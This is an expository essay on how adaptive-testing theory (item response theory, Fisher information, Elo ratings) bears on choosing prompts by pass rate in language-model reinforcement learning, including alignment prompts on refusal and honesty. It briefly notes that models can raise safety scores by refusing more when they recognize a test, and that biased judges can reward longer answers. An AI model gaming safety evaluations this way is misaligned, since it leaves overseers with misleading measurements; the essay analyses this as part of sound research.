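# What adaptive testing shows about matching alignment-training prompts to a model's ability

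## How adaptive tests choose questions and how training uses prompts

In computerized adaptive testing (CAT), a program scores each answer at once and uses the result to choose the next question. Strong candidates soon get hard questions and weak candidates easy ones, but all are scored on the same scale. The GMAT business-school exam, the US nursing licence exam and the aptitude test of the US armed forces work this way. Adaptive testing predates computers. Weiss (2011) explains in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* that in Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test, a psychologist moved each child up and down through graded sets of questions to find one level where the child got everything right and another where the child got nothing right. Binet assigned each question to the age group in which about half the children answered it correctly.

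Developers of large language models now select training prompts similarly. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further by having it answer prompts and rewarding good answers. Many discard prompts that the model always passes or always fails. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common filter that samples perhaps 16 answers to each prompt before training starts and keeps the prompts that the model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. Other developers repeat the check during training. Difficulty matching means choosing prompts so that the current model's pass rate is near a target, often one half. Lambert's examples come mostly from mathematics and programming, where a checker can verify answers. It is less obvious that difficulty matching suits prompts that teach a model to be honest or when to refuse. Some of the problems with using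 it on these prompts are familiar to test developers, who have had computers choose questions by estimated ability since the 1970s.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the language of testing, one question is an item. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the chance of passing an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The two-parameter version needs two numbers for each item and one for each test-taker:

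P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a pass. θ (theta) is the person's ability, on a scale that testers usually set so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of passing is one half. Discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. With a = 1, someone one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73 percent of the time, and someone one unit below passes 27 percent of the time. With a = 2, the figures are 88 and 12 percent.

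Testers can't observe a, b or θ directly, so they infer them from records of which test-takers passed which items. Inferring the item parameters, a and b, is called calibration, and it must be done with earlier test-takers' answers before an adaptive test can start.

The same equations apply when the test-takers are language models instead of people. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) treats models as respondents and benchmark questions as items, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also selects the questions adaptively for each model. Giving each model a single ability value θ is a simplification, since models can have several traits and differ in which items favour them.

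The Rasch model, an older and simpler version, gives every item the same discrimination, so items differ only in difficulty. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using the answers of 192 language models to safety benchmarks. They rejected it, finding that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark.

### What makes an item worth asking

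Fisher information expresses how much one answer to an item should narrow the estimate of ability. For the two-parameter model the formula is short:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when a pass and a fail are equally likely, and it shrinks towards zero as either outcome becomes certain. This part of the formula gives more weight to items at the test-taker's own level. The factor a² gives more weight to items with high discrimination. At the same chance of passing, doubling an item's discrimination quadruples the information it provides.

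Suppose the current estimate is θ = 0 and three items remain in the bank.

| Item | a | b | Chance of passing at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Sharp | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.79 |
| Remote | 1 | 3 | 5% | 0.05 |

The adaptive test chooses the sharp item, although the test-taker will probably fail it, because it provides about three times as much information as the item whose difficulty fits perfectly. With discrimination (a) held at 2, the sharp item's difficulty would have to rise to about 1.3, where the chance of passing is only 7 percent, before the two items were equally informative.

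More informative items make the test shorter. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.25 requires a total of 16. Reaching that total would take 64 answers if every item were as informative as the matched one, but only 21 if every item were as informative as the sharp one.

Plain-language accounts of adaptive testing tend to put difficulty first. *Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss and Şahin, 2024) describes a program that finds items with a difficulty close to the estimated ability, then picks the most discriminating of them. Applied strictly to the three items above, this rule would select the matched item and obtain a third of the available information. In a bank of several hundred good items, it should agree far more often with the rule of choosing the most informative item, because a highly discriminating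 item of about the right difficulty is usually available. Choosing for information therefore usually matches difficulty to ability as a by-product, which is why Weiss and Şahin can report that nearly every test-taker, strong or weak, answers about half the items correctly.

This distinction matters for training because a pass rate estimates P but not a. Matching prompts by difficulty therefore amounts to running an adaptive test that assumes all prompts discriminate equally well. If a grader flips a coin, for example, every model passes half the time, regardless of ability. A filter on pass rates would keep that prompt as ideal, even though its discrimination, and therefore its information, is zero.

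### The adaptive loop

The usual reference for the full procedure is Weiss and Kingsbury (1984), in *Application of Computerized Adaptive Testing to Educational Problems*. David Weiss, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, went through the steps again in the 2011 paper:

1. **Estimate.** With no answers yet, the program starts from an average ability, from something the examiner already knows about the person, or from a random value near the middle of the scale.
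2. **Select.** The program computes the information of every unused item at the current estimate and takes the highest. Left alone, this rule would hand the same few items to nearly everybody, so working tests add exposure control, a limit on how often an item appears.
3. **Answer.** The test-taker responds and the program scores the response immediately.
4. **Update.** The program estimates θ afresh from all the answers so far, along with a standard error. A pass moves the estimate up and a fail moves it down.
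5. **Stop.** The test ends when the standard error falls below a set value or the number of items reaches a limit. If the purpose is only to sort people into pass and fail, it can end as soon as the whole error band lies on one side of the cutoff.

The update doesn't work on its own at the beginning, because the best-fitting ability is infinitely high after only passes and infinitely low after only fails. One remedy is to assume temporarily that abilities follow a normal distribution. A fail on the sharp item in the example would then lower the estimate from 0 to about −0.32, while a pass would raise it to about 0.75. The pass moves the estimate further because it was the less likely result.

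Weiss prints the complete record of one such test, in which the estimate swung widely before settling from about the tenth item. The program began with an estimate of −0.24 and went straight to the hardest items in the bank to force an early mixture of passes and fails. The examinee passed two of them and failed the next, which put the estimate at 2.52. A run of wrong answers then lowered it to 0.36 by the eighth item, with a standard error of 1.00, as large as at the start. Every question after that had a difficulty between 0.9 and 1.75, meaning that people at that level on the scale would pass it about half the time. The test stopped at its limit of 40 items with an estimate of 1.55 and a standard error of 0.22, slightly above the target of 0.20.

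A fixed test can't match its questions to everyone's ability. Weiss calculated that a conventional 50-item test, with every item at medium difficulty, had a standard error of about 0.12 for people of average ability and above 0.50 for people 1.8 units above average, for whom nearly every item was too easy. Adaptive tests avoid most of that loss of precision. Weiss and Şahin cite half a century of studies in which these tests cut test length by at least half and were just as precise.

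### How a model learns from prompts

Developers first pretrain a language model to continue text from a very large collection. They then fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the stages that follow, notes that the model can still give unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe answers after fine-tuning. Two methods for dealing with this problem are relevant here.

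Reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers. The trainer draws a prompt, samples several complete answers to it, grades them, and adjusts the model's internal weights so that answers with high grades become more probable. Each sampled answer is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that pass is the pass rate, p. The grade may come from a program that checks a result or from another language model acting as judge. It may also come from a reward model, a network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. In symbols, the trainer looks for the model π that maximizes

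average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the model as it stood at the start and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities of π have moved away from it. The number β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the model from wandering into odd text that happens to score well, though Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models leave it out.

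One widely used version, group relative policy optimization, compares the rollouts on a prompt with one another by subtracting the group's mean grade from each grade and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight answers, graded 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If four pass, each passing answer gets a push of +1 and each failing answer a push of −1. If only two pass, the passing answers get +1.73 and the failing ones −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is, in short, why trainers like pass rates in the middle.

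A model may fail to learn from prompts on which it almost never succeeds. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded small models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5 percent of the time learned to do so reliably, after 40 training steps with no clear improvement. Another, with a starting rate of about 0.5 percent, never learned it. The obstacle was the all-or-nothing grading. Clay and colleagues conclude that with accurate partial credit for near misses, training can teach even behaviour that the starting model almost never shows.

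Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without rollouts during training. Its raw material is the preference pair, a prompt with a better answer and a worse one, usually collected in advance. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a trainer can pursue the same objective as above, reward minus penalty, by minimizing a simple loss over such pairs:

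L = −log σ( β · log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) )

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer after reading the prompt, and π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the same S-shaped curve as in the two-parameter model. The first term inside the brackets measures how much more probable the better answer has become since training began, and the second measures this for the worse answer. The loss falls as the first term increases relative to the second.

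At the start the two copies are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss on every pair is −log(0.5), or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer while halving that of the worse one. The difference inside the brackets is then 0.139, and the loss drops to 0.626. Each pair also has a weight in the update, which depends on how badly the model orders the two answers. The weight starts at 0.5 for all pairs, falls for those the model has learned to order correctly and rises for those it gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

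So DPO already mildly favors pairs the model hasn't learned. But it has no pass rate, because it doesn't sample fresh answers, so the trainer has to define a pair's "difficulty" using some other quantity.

### What counts as a pass in alignment

A mathematics prompt has a right answer, but an alignment prompt is graded on whether the model behaves as somebody wants. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled a suite of benchmarks that grade this behavior as pass or fail. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the model passes by refusing. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,318 harmless requests that look harmful, it passes by answering. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the model passes by answering truthfully. These benchmarks are tests, but a trainer who wants to reward the same behavior needs similar grades.

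A test item includes the grader as well as the request. AdvBench uses a program that looks for particular strings of text, OR-Bench-Hard uses another language model, and TruthfulQA uses an automatic scorer. A string matcher could pass an answer that opens with an apology and then complies, while a careful judge would fail it. The same request may therefore have a different difficulty and discrimination under a different grader.

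### The analogy and its weak points

Put side by side, the two practices line up well.

| Adaptive test | Training with difficulty matching |
|---|---|
| Test-taker | Current version of the model |
| Item | Prompt together with its grader |
| Item bank | Pool of training prompts |
| Predicted chance of a pass, P | Pass rate over several rollouts, p |
| Take the item with the most information | Take prompts with a pass rate near the target |
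| Revise the estimate of θ | Revise the model |

A trainer can estimate the chance of a pass more directly than a tester can, by having the language model answer the same prompt 16 times and counting the passes. A person answers each item only once, so the tester needs a statistical model to estimate that chance.

The last row of the table marks a problem, because an adaptive test assumes that the test-taker's ability stays fixed, while training deliberately changes the model after every batch. A test's estimate after item 40 draws on all 40 answers, which makes sense only if the test-taker's ability was the same throughout. Even when testers want to measure change, they use separate tests. In the method Weiss describes, the later test runs until its error band no longer overlaps the earlier test's, or until it is clear that no significant change has occurred. In training, a pass rate from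 the first day is out of date by the third, and pooling old answers with new ones averages over different models. An item's difficulty and discrimination may not stay fixed either. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* holds both fixed while it estimates a model's ability, which is reasonable for finished models. But a model that has trained on an item may come to pass it without improving on the trait that the item measures for other models.

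Testers and trainers also have different purposes. Testers want to estimate ability and trainers want to improve it, so an item can be useful to one and useless to the other. An item with a discrimination of 4 and a 5 percent chance of a pass has an information of 0.76, almost as much as the sharp item, so it is useful to a tester. But a trainer who samples eight rollouts will see eight failures about two times in three, and then the model learns nothing from it. Conversely, grades that carry no information can still change a model. Clay and colleagues trained models on random rewards and found that the effect depended on the prompts. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, random rewards could raise performance in a model that was already likely to give the correct answers. On a broad mixture, they made the model's output more random and damaged its capabilities. Fisher information doesn't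 account for these effects, or for whether what a model learns from one prompt carries over to others.

On a safety item, θ is a tendency to behave as the grader rewards, and calling it an "ability" would be misleading. That alone does not rule out adaptive testing. Weiss also uses θ for attitudes and personality traits, and reports on an adaptive version of a psychiatric questionnaire with more than 600 yes-or-no items. On its mood scale, an average of 27 adaptively chosen items separated people with and without bipolar disorder by 1.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 for all 161 items.

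A tendency is easier to fake on a test than an ability. Recognizing an exam won't help a model solve an equation that is beyond it, but nearly any model can refuse more often when it recognizes one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give this as one reason to distrust a plain safety score.

The shape of the curve is a deeper difficulty. In the two-parameter model more θ is always better. For many tendencies, too much is as bad as too little, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of 1 percent. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless model takes the long shot and a timid one takes the sure $10, so success requires a level of risk aversion within a band. They replace the single curve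 with a product of two:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

The resulting curve is hill-shaped. The chance of success is about one half at each edge of the band, b_low and b_high, and the factor A scales the peak to 1. As b_high goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model. To test the formula, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote deliberately easy tasks, so that lack of skill would not affect the results, and pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone.

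When a model's pass rate rises and then falls as a tendency grows stronger, it equals one half at two points, so the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the model has too little of the tendency or too much. A similar problem arises with refusals across different prompts. As a model becomes readier to refuse, its pass rate rises on harmful requests and falls on harmless look-alikes. A batch in which every prompt has a pass rate of exactly one half can therefore contain prompts that train the model in opposite directions. Each grader rewards the right behavior for its own prompt, but the net effect on the model depends on the mix of prompts, which difficulty matching does not control.

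## Reinforcement learning on problems a model solves half the time

Mathematics problems largely avoid these complications. More skill means a higher pass rate, and a short program can check the answer. Since 2025, several research groups have built training methods for such problems around a pass rate of one half, which is also the difficulty a simple adaptive test would choose for its questions.

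### Reward variance and mixed groups

Suppose a rollout earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the model passes with probability p. The average reward is then p. A pass lies 1 − p above that average and a fail lies p below it, so the variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, is the Fisher information of the two-parameter model with discrimination a = 1. A tester who treats all items as equally discriminating and a trainer who wants the most varied rewards will therefore choose the same items. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) scores training prompts by this product.

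Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), grades have to vary within a group for the model to learn anything. With eight rollouts, the chance that all pass is p⁸ and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)⁸. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
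| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Low pass rates waste rollouts as often as the correspondingly high ones. If a model passes a prompt 2 percent of the time, all eight rollouts will fail, and so be wasted, 85 percent of the time.

As the pass rate p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the variance of the grades falls by a quarter, but the chance that a group of eight rollouts is mixed, with some passing and some failing, falls by less than a tenth. How much a trainer loses by missing the middle depends on how the update is calculated. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected squared size of a prompt's update is proportional to p(1 − p) for a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean grade but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the division, the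 squared advantages in a mixed group of eight always add up to eight, however many rollouts pass. Their expected total then depends on p only through the chance of a mixed group, and a pass rate of 0.7 is nearly as good as 0.5. That makes a fairly wide band reasonable, such as the 0.25 to 0.75 in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Predicting the pass rate

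Measuring pass rates is slow. In one of Sun and colleagues' set-ups, generating the rollouts for 512 prompts took 110 seconds on eight graphics processors, nearly half the time of a training step. A trainer who measures every candidate prompt and then discards most of them may lose more time than the selection saves. Each measurement is also useful for only a short time.

In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) predict the model's success rate on each prompt instead of measuring it. The prediction comes from a second network, the value model. They train the main model on prompts with predicted success rates near 50 percent, and update the value model alongside it so that the predictions keep up with its changing ability. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, this method found suitable prompts 12.1 times as fast as filtering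 by rollouts. On DeepScaleR, another mathematics set, it was 16.9 times as fast. These speedups cover only the search for prompts. Over the whole training run, the method either scored highest or reached comparable scores in much less time. The chosen prompts grew harder as the model improved.

Gao and colleagues supported their target with both theory and experiments. Across several models and datasets, they found that prompts with a success rate of roughly 50 percent gave the fastest progress per sample.

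Sun and colleagues predict a question's difficulty from similar questions. Every second training step, they draw 256 questions at random, have the current model answer each one eight times, and record how often it fails. For any other question, the predicted failure rate is a weighted average of those 256 measured rates, with the most weight on the most similar questions. If the model always fails one of the 256 questions about inverse trigonometric functions, the prediction for a closely related question will be close to 100 percent. A small network then corrects the predictions using the average and spread of the measured rates. The trainer samples questions with a probability that falls exponentially as the predicted failure rate moves away from one half.

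Borrowing information from similar questions has an advantage over keeping a separate record for each prompt, because separate records are reliable only for prompts that the trainer uses often (*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, 2026).

Sun and colleagues tested their method on six combinations of model and dataset, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The predictions correlated with the measured failure rates at 0.70 to 0.78, and the selected batches contained about 25 percent more questions with mixed groups than random batches did. Training needed 13 to 57 percent fewer steps to match the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO. Total training time fell by 23 to 62 percent, partly because of a second technique, reusing recent rollouts. Since ordinary GRPO drew its questions at random, the comparison is good evidence for avoiding questions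 that the model always passes or always fails, but it doesn't show whether a target of 0.5 is better than one of 0.7.

### Adjusting a problem with hints

A trainer can change a problem's difficulty instead of looking for problems that are already at the right level. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this in *Staying in the Sweet Spot* by adding a hint, made up of the first steps of a worked solution. Their method, SEELE, searches for the hint length at which the model solves the problem half the time.

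To predict that length they borrow a curve from item response theory, the three-parameter model, which adds a floor for lucky guesses to the two-parameter model. Written for hints, it is:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−k(h − h₀)))

Here h is the share of the solution that the hint reveals, and c is the pass rate from luck alone. The number k determines how steeply the pass rate rises as the hint gets longer, and h₀ is the share at which the curve is halfway between c and 1. Suppose for one problem c is 0, k is 10 and h₀ is 0.6. The model passes 12 percent of the time if the hint reveals 40 percent of the solution, 50 percent if it reveals 60 percent, and 88 percent if it reveals 80 percent. As training makes the model better at the problem, h₀ falls and a shorter hint gives the same pass rate.

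The trainer doesn't know c, k and h₀ in advance, so SEELE splits the 32 rollouts on each problem into four rounds of eight. The first round reveals almost the whole solution. After each round, the program fits the curve to the results so far and finds the hint length for the next round, where the predicted pass rate is 50 percent. This works much like an adaptive test, except that it varies the hint instead of the problem. The last hint length becomes the starting point when the problem comes up again. In the experiments, pass rates were close to 50 percent by the third and fourth rounds.

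Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 34.2 percent after training with SEELE and 24.2 percent after ordinary GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model already specialized in mathematics, the scores were closer, at 59.0 and 55.7 percent. Much of the ten-point gain comes from the choice of training problems. Li and colleagues kept only the 22,000 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed, so without hints the smaller model probably failed most of them in every rollout and learned little from them.

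In a further comparison on the smaller model, little of the gain came from matching difficulty. Hints of random length brought its score to 32.1 percent, which accounts for roughly eight of the ten points gained. Choosing the length with a straight-line fit raised the score to 33.1 percent, and using the curve from item response theory instead added the last 1.1 points.

This method would be hard to use for teaching refusals. Li and colleagues note that their control over difficulty gets coarser when solutions are short, and a refusal may be only a sentence or two long. Once a hint has supplied the opening words of a refusal, they almost entirely determine the rest of the response.

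### Problems with the same pass rate can teach different amounts

Li and colleagues also derive the 50 percent target mathematically, and their derivation shows where discrimination drops out. They ask how much one update on a problem can reduce the training loss. At first the answer depends on how strongly the problem's pass rate responds to small changes in the model's weights. They then replace that response with the largest value it could have, which gives

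reduction in loss ≤ p(1 − p) / 2β

where β is the price of moving away from the earlier model. This limit is highest at p = 0.5, but a problem can fall far short of it. If no small change in the weights affects the pass rate, the model learns nothing, even at exactly 50 percent.

That responsiveness is the closest thing in training to an item's discrimination. An item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, so the tenfold differences that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found would make one safety item a hundred times as informative as another with the same pass rate. None of the methods above chooses problems by responsiveness. SEELE estimates a slope, k, but uses it only to set the hint.

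Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, describe an experiment in which models with similar scores later learned very different amounts. They invented an arithmetic task with relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions that went only forwards, only backwards, or one way or the other at random. All three versions then solved about 80 percent of short problems.

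During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60 percent and the backward-only version at about 50, while the version that had seen both methods reached at least 95. That version already had the right method for each kind of problem and only had to learn when to use each. The forward-only version had passed 60 to 65 percent of the short problems that called for working backwards, a rate that a typical difficulty filter would accept, but it made essentially no progress on the longer ones.

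One alternative is to choose prompts by how much they improve the model. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trains a selector to do this. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model reached a higher peak score within 100 steps than it did with Prompt Curriculum Learning. So using more than the pass rate to choose prompts seems to help, at least for small models on reasoning problems.

### Guessing and the 85 percent rule

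Even for a tester, one half is the best pass rate only when nobody can pass by luck. In the three-parameter model, Fisher information is highest at a pass rate of

P = (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4

Without guessing, a test item measures ability most precisely when the test-taker has a 50 percent chance of passing it. That figure rises to 68 percent for a question with four options, where c, the chance of guessing correctly, is 0.25, and to 81 percent for a yes-or-no question. Easier items are better when guessing is possible because a pass on a hard one may well be luck. Reward variance still peaks at 50 percent, since a lucky pass earns the same reward as any other, so trainers who maximize it would choose harder problems than testers would.

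Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, reach a similar figure by asking how fast a learner improves. Their learner makes two-way choices, such as whether most of the dots on a screen are moving left or right. It perceives evidence of strength Δ, blurred by random noise, and makes a mistake when the noise outweighs the evidence. Its skill, s, is one divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For bell-shaped noise, a small gain in skill lowers the error rate by an amount proportional to

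Δ · exp(−(sΔ)² / 2)

The exponential is tiny on very easy choices because the learner rarely makes mistakes. On very hard ones, Δ is close to zero and sharper perception barely helps. The product is largest when sΔ = 1, where the learner is right 84 percent of the time. Other kinds of noise move the optimum to 82 or 75 percent. In simulations with a small neural network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, test accuracy peaked when training accuracy was about 85 percent. Test accuracy was around 10 points lower at the worst training accuracy tested.

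This is consistent with the findings on mathematics problems. In a two-way choice, a learner can be right half the time by guessing, so choices that hard give it no evidence to learn from. A model that solves an open-ended mathematics problem half the time does far better than chance. Wilson and colleagues leave open how the rule changes with more than two options or with training in batches, and they note that some learners have no best difficulty. Their analysis supports adjusting difficulty as the learner improves. With bell-shaped noise, skill grows with the square root of time if the error rate stays constant, but far more slowly if the difficulty stays constant.

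Many alignment prompts are more like the dot task than an open-ended problem, because the model must either refuse or answer. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless look-alikes could pass half of them by chance. This weakens the case for a 50 percent target on such prompts. It doesn't establish an 85 percent target either, because Wilson and colleagues didn't study training that compares groups of rollouts.

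### Whether practice at one level carries over to others

Difficulty matching concentrates training on prompts the model solves about half the time. Users also send much easier and much harder prompts, so it matters whether what the model learns carries over to those.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, using difficulty estimates from item response theory. They fitted the Rasch model to the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, then sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

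The gains were mostly confined to bins of neighbouring difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest questions did well on other easy ones, but their performance fell quickly in the harder half. Training on the hardest questions of another benchmark, BBH, made models worse at the easy ones than before fine-tuning. On the science questions of ARC, gains hardly transferred in either direction. Grade-school arithmetic was a partial exception, with moderate transfer in the Qwen models but little in the Llama models.

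Earlier studies disagreed about how much training on hard data helps. Kordi and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which training on easy data worked almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data, and one from 2025 in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples beat training on all of them. They suspect that coarse splits and human ratings of difficulty explain part of the disagreement. In their own data, human measures such as school grade or answer length mostly had little or no correlation with difficulty for models, and the highest correlation was 0.56.

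Their results apply only indirectly to difficulty matching. Their experiments trained models to imitate given answers, which may generalize differently from reinforcement learning, and the bins were small, with only 117 questions each for ARC. A difficulty-matched run also moves to harder prompts as the model improves, instead of staying in one bin. The main risk is that the model will start to fail the easy prompts it has left behind. Those prompts will return to the selection if the trainer keeps estimating pass rates for the whole pool, but not if it permanently discards prompts the model has mastered.

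Moving to harder problems seems necessary. In the relabelled arithmetic task, models became better at carrying out a method only when reinforcement learning used longer problems than fine-tuning had. More training at the same length didn't improve results on unfamiliar problems. But a fixed order from easy to hard may not be enough. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* reports that this order had no robust advantage over random order in deductive reasoning, with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues chose questions by the current model's predicted failure rate. On both models they tried, this worked better than a fixed schedule based on another language model's advance ratings of the questions.

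If safety prompts behave like these benchmarks, a model that has practised on borderline requests won't necessarily handle blatant ones better, and could handle them worse. A trainer who matches prompts to the model's ability would need to keep testing the model on both kinds of request.

### When a judge model gives the grade

Sun, Li, Krishnamurthy and their colleagues all rewarded correct final answers. Deciding whether an answer is honest or a refusal is appropriate usually takes judgment, which trainers often leave to another language model. The pass rate then depends on that model's errors as well as on the answers of the model being trained.

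Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones, with independent errors, and the model gives a good answer 98 percent of the time. With an accurate grader, only 15 percent of groups of eight answers would be mixed, containing both passes and failures, so a filter would normally drop the prompt as mastered. With this judge, the pass rate is 79 percent and 85 percent of groups are mixed, so the filter would usually keep the prompt. More than nine in ten of the failing answers are good answers the judge wrongly failed, and training will push the model away from them.

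Even when the model really does give good answers half the time, most of the reward variance can be noise. If q is the share of good answers, the variance under this judge is

p(1 − p) = 0.36 q(1 − q) + 0.16

The first term comes from real differences in quality between answers, and the second comes from the judge's errors. At q = 0.5 they are 0.09 and 0.16, so the judge's errors account for almost two thirds of the variance.

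If the judge passes or fails responses at random with equal probability, Sun and colleagues' formula gives the prompt the largest expected update, because it measures the size of the update but not whether its direction is useful. Over many groups, these updates cancel out and only add noise to training.

Difficulty matching could make this worse over time. Sun and colleagues point out that their method tends to move on to other questions by itself, because a question's pass rate drifts away from one half as the model learns it. If a prompt's pass rate is one half because the judge's scoring is noisy, it won't drift for this reason. As the model masters the other prompts and they leave the selection, the noisy ones will make up a growing share of what remains.

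A trainer can look for such prompts by having the judge grade the same answer several times, perhaps with slight changes in wording. If the grades for one answer vary as much as the grades for different answers, the model can learn little from the prompt. In *Better Prompt Optimization with Fewer Prompts*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar split when searching for a better system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. They separate the reward variance between system prompts from the random variance between responses, and find that the search succeeds only when the variance between system prompts is large enough.

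Grading the same answers repeatedly won't reveal a judge's consistent bias. A judge that always passes long answers and fails short ones will give the same grades each time. A 50 percent pass rate may then mean only that half the answers were long, and training on that prompt will teach the model to write longer ones.

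## Maths Garden and the problem of measuring a learner who is changing

Difficulty matching depends on current pass rates, and training changes those rates at every step. Psychologists at the University of Amsterdam had a similar problem when they built Maths Garden, a website where Dutch children practise arithmetic. They wanted to give each child exercises of suitable difficulty, but the children kept learning and nobody had measured how hard the exercises were. *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model* (Klinkenberg, Straatemeier and van der Maas, 2011) describes a way to estimate each child's ability and each exercise's difficulty from the same answers. Over ten months, 3,648 children completed more than 3.5 million problems on the site.

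An ordinary adaptive test would not have worked for Maths Garden, because it needs calibrated items and an ability that stays fixed. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) reports about 160,000 exercises across Maths Garden and its two sister sites for languages, too many to calibrate in advance.

### A chess rating for every child and every exercise

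The solution came from chess, where the Elo system raises a player's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss, by a larger amount when the result is more surprising. Maths Garden treats each answer as a game between a child and an exercise. In its simplest form, the update is

θ_new = θ_old + K(S − E)

b_new = b_old − K(S − E)

S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. E is the Rasch model's predicted chance of a correct answer, given the two current ratings, and K sets the step size.

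For example, a child rated 0.5 is expected to pass an exercise rated −0.6 75 percent of the time, because their ratings differ by 1.1. If K is 0.3, a correct answer raises the child's rating by 0.3 × 0.25, to 0.575, and lowers the exercise's to −0.675. A wrong answer is less expected, so it moves both ratings three times as far, the child's down to 0.275 and the exercise's up to −0.375. If the child does pass three such exercises in four, the gains and losses roughly cancel.

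A large K lets the rating keep up with a fast learner, but it also makes the rating fluctuate with lucky and unlucky answers. The first version of Maths Garden therefore adjusted K to the uncertainty about a child's rating, which fell to zero over 40 answers and returned to its maximum after 30 days without play. The developers later switched to a rule that raises K when a child has recently scored consistently above or consistently below expectation, because either pattern suggests that the rating is out of date.

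Klinkenberg and colleagues aimed for an average success rate of 75 percent, and children can now choose between settings of 60, 75 and 90 percent. The designers chose a rate above 50 percent because they thought failing half the exercises would discourage children. Easier exercises measure ability less precisely. With discrimination at 1, an answer at a 75 percent pass rate provides 0.19 units of information, compared with 0.25 at 50 percent, so reaching the same precision takes a third more answers. At 90 percent, it takes nearly three times as many as at 50 percent.

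To recover some of that information, Maths Garden also scores speed. At first, children lost more of the site's play coins for a fast wrong answer than for a slow one. With a time limit of 20 seconds, a mistake after 8 seconds lost them 12 coins. Schools reported that children hated the penalty, and since 2019 a mistake on the same problem has usually lost them 2 coins, however quickly they answered.

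A language model doesn't get discouraged, so the designers' reason for choosing a 75 percent target doesn't apply to training. However, the problem they had with the ratings also arises in training.

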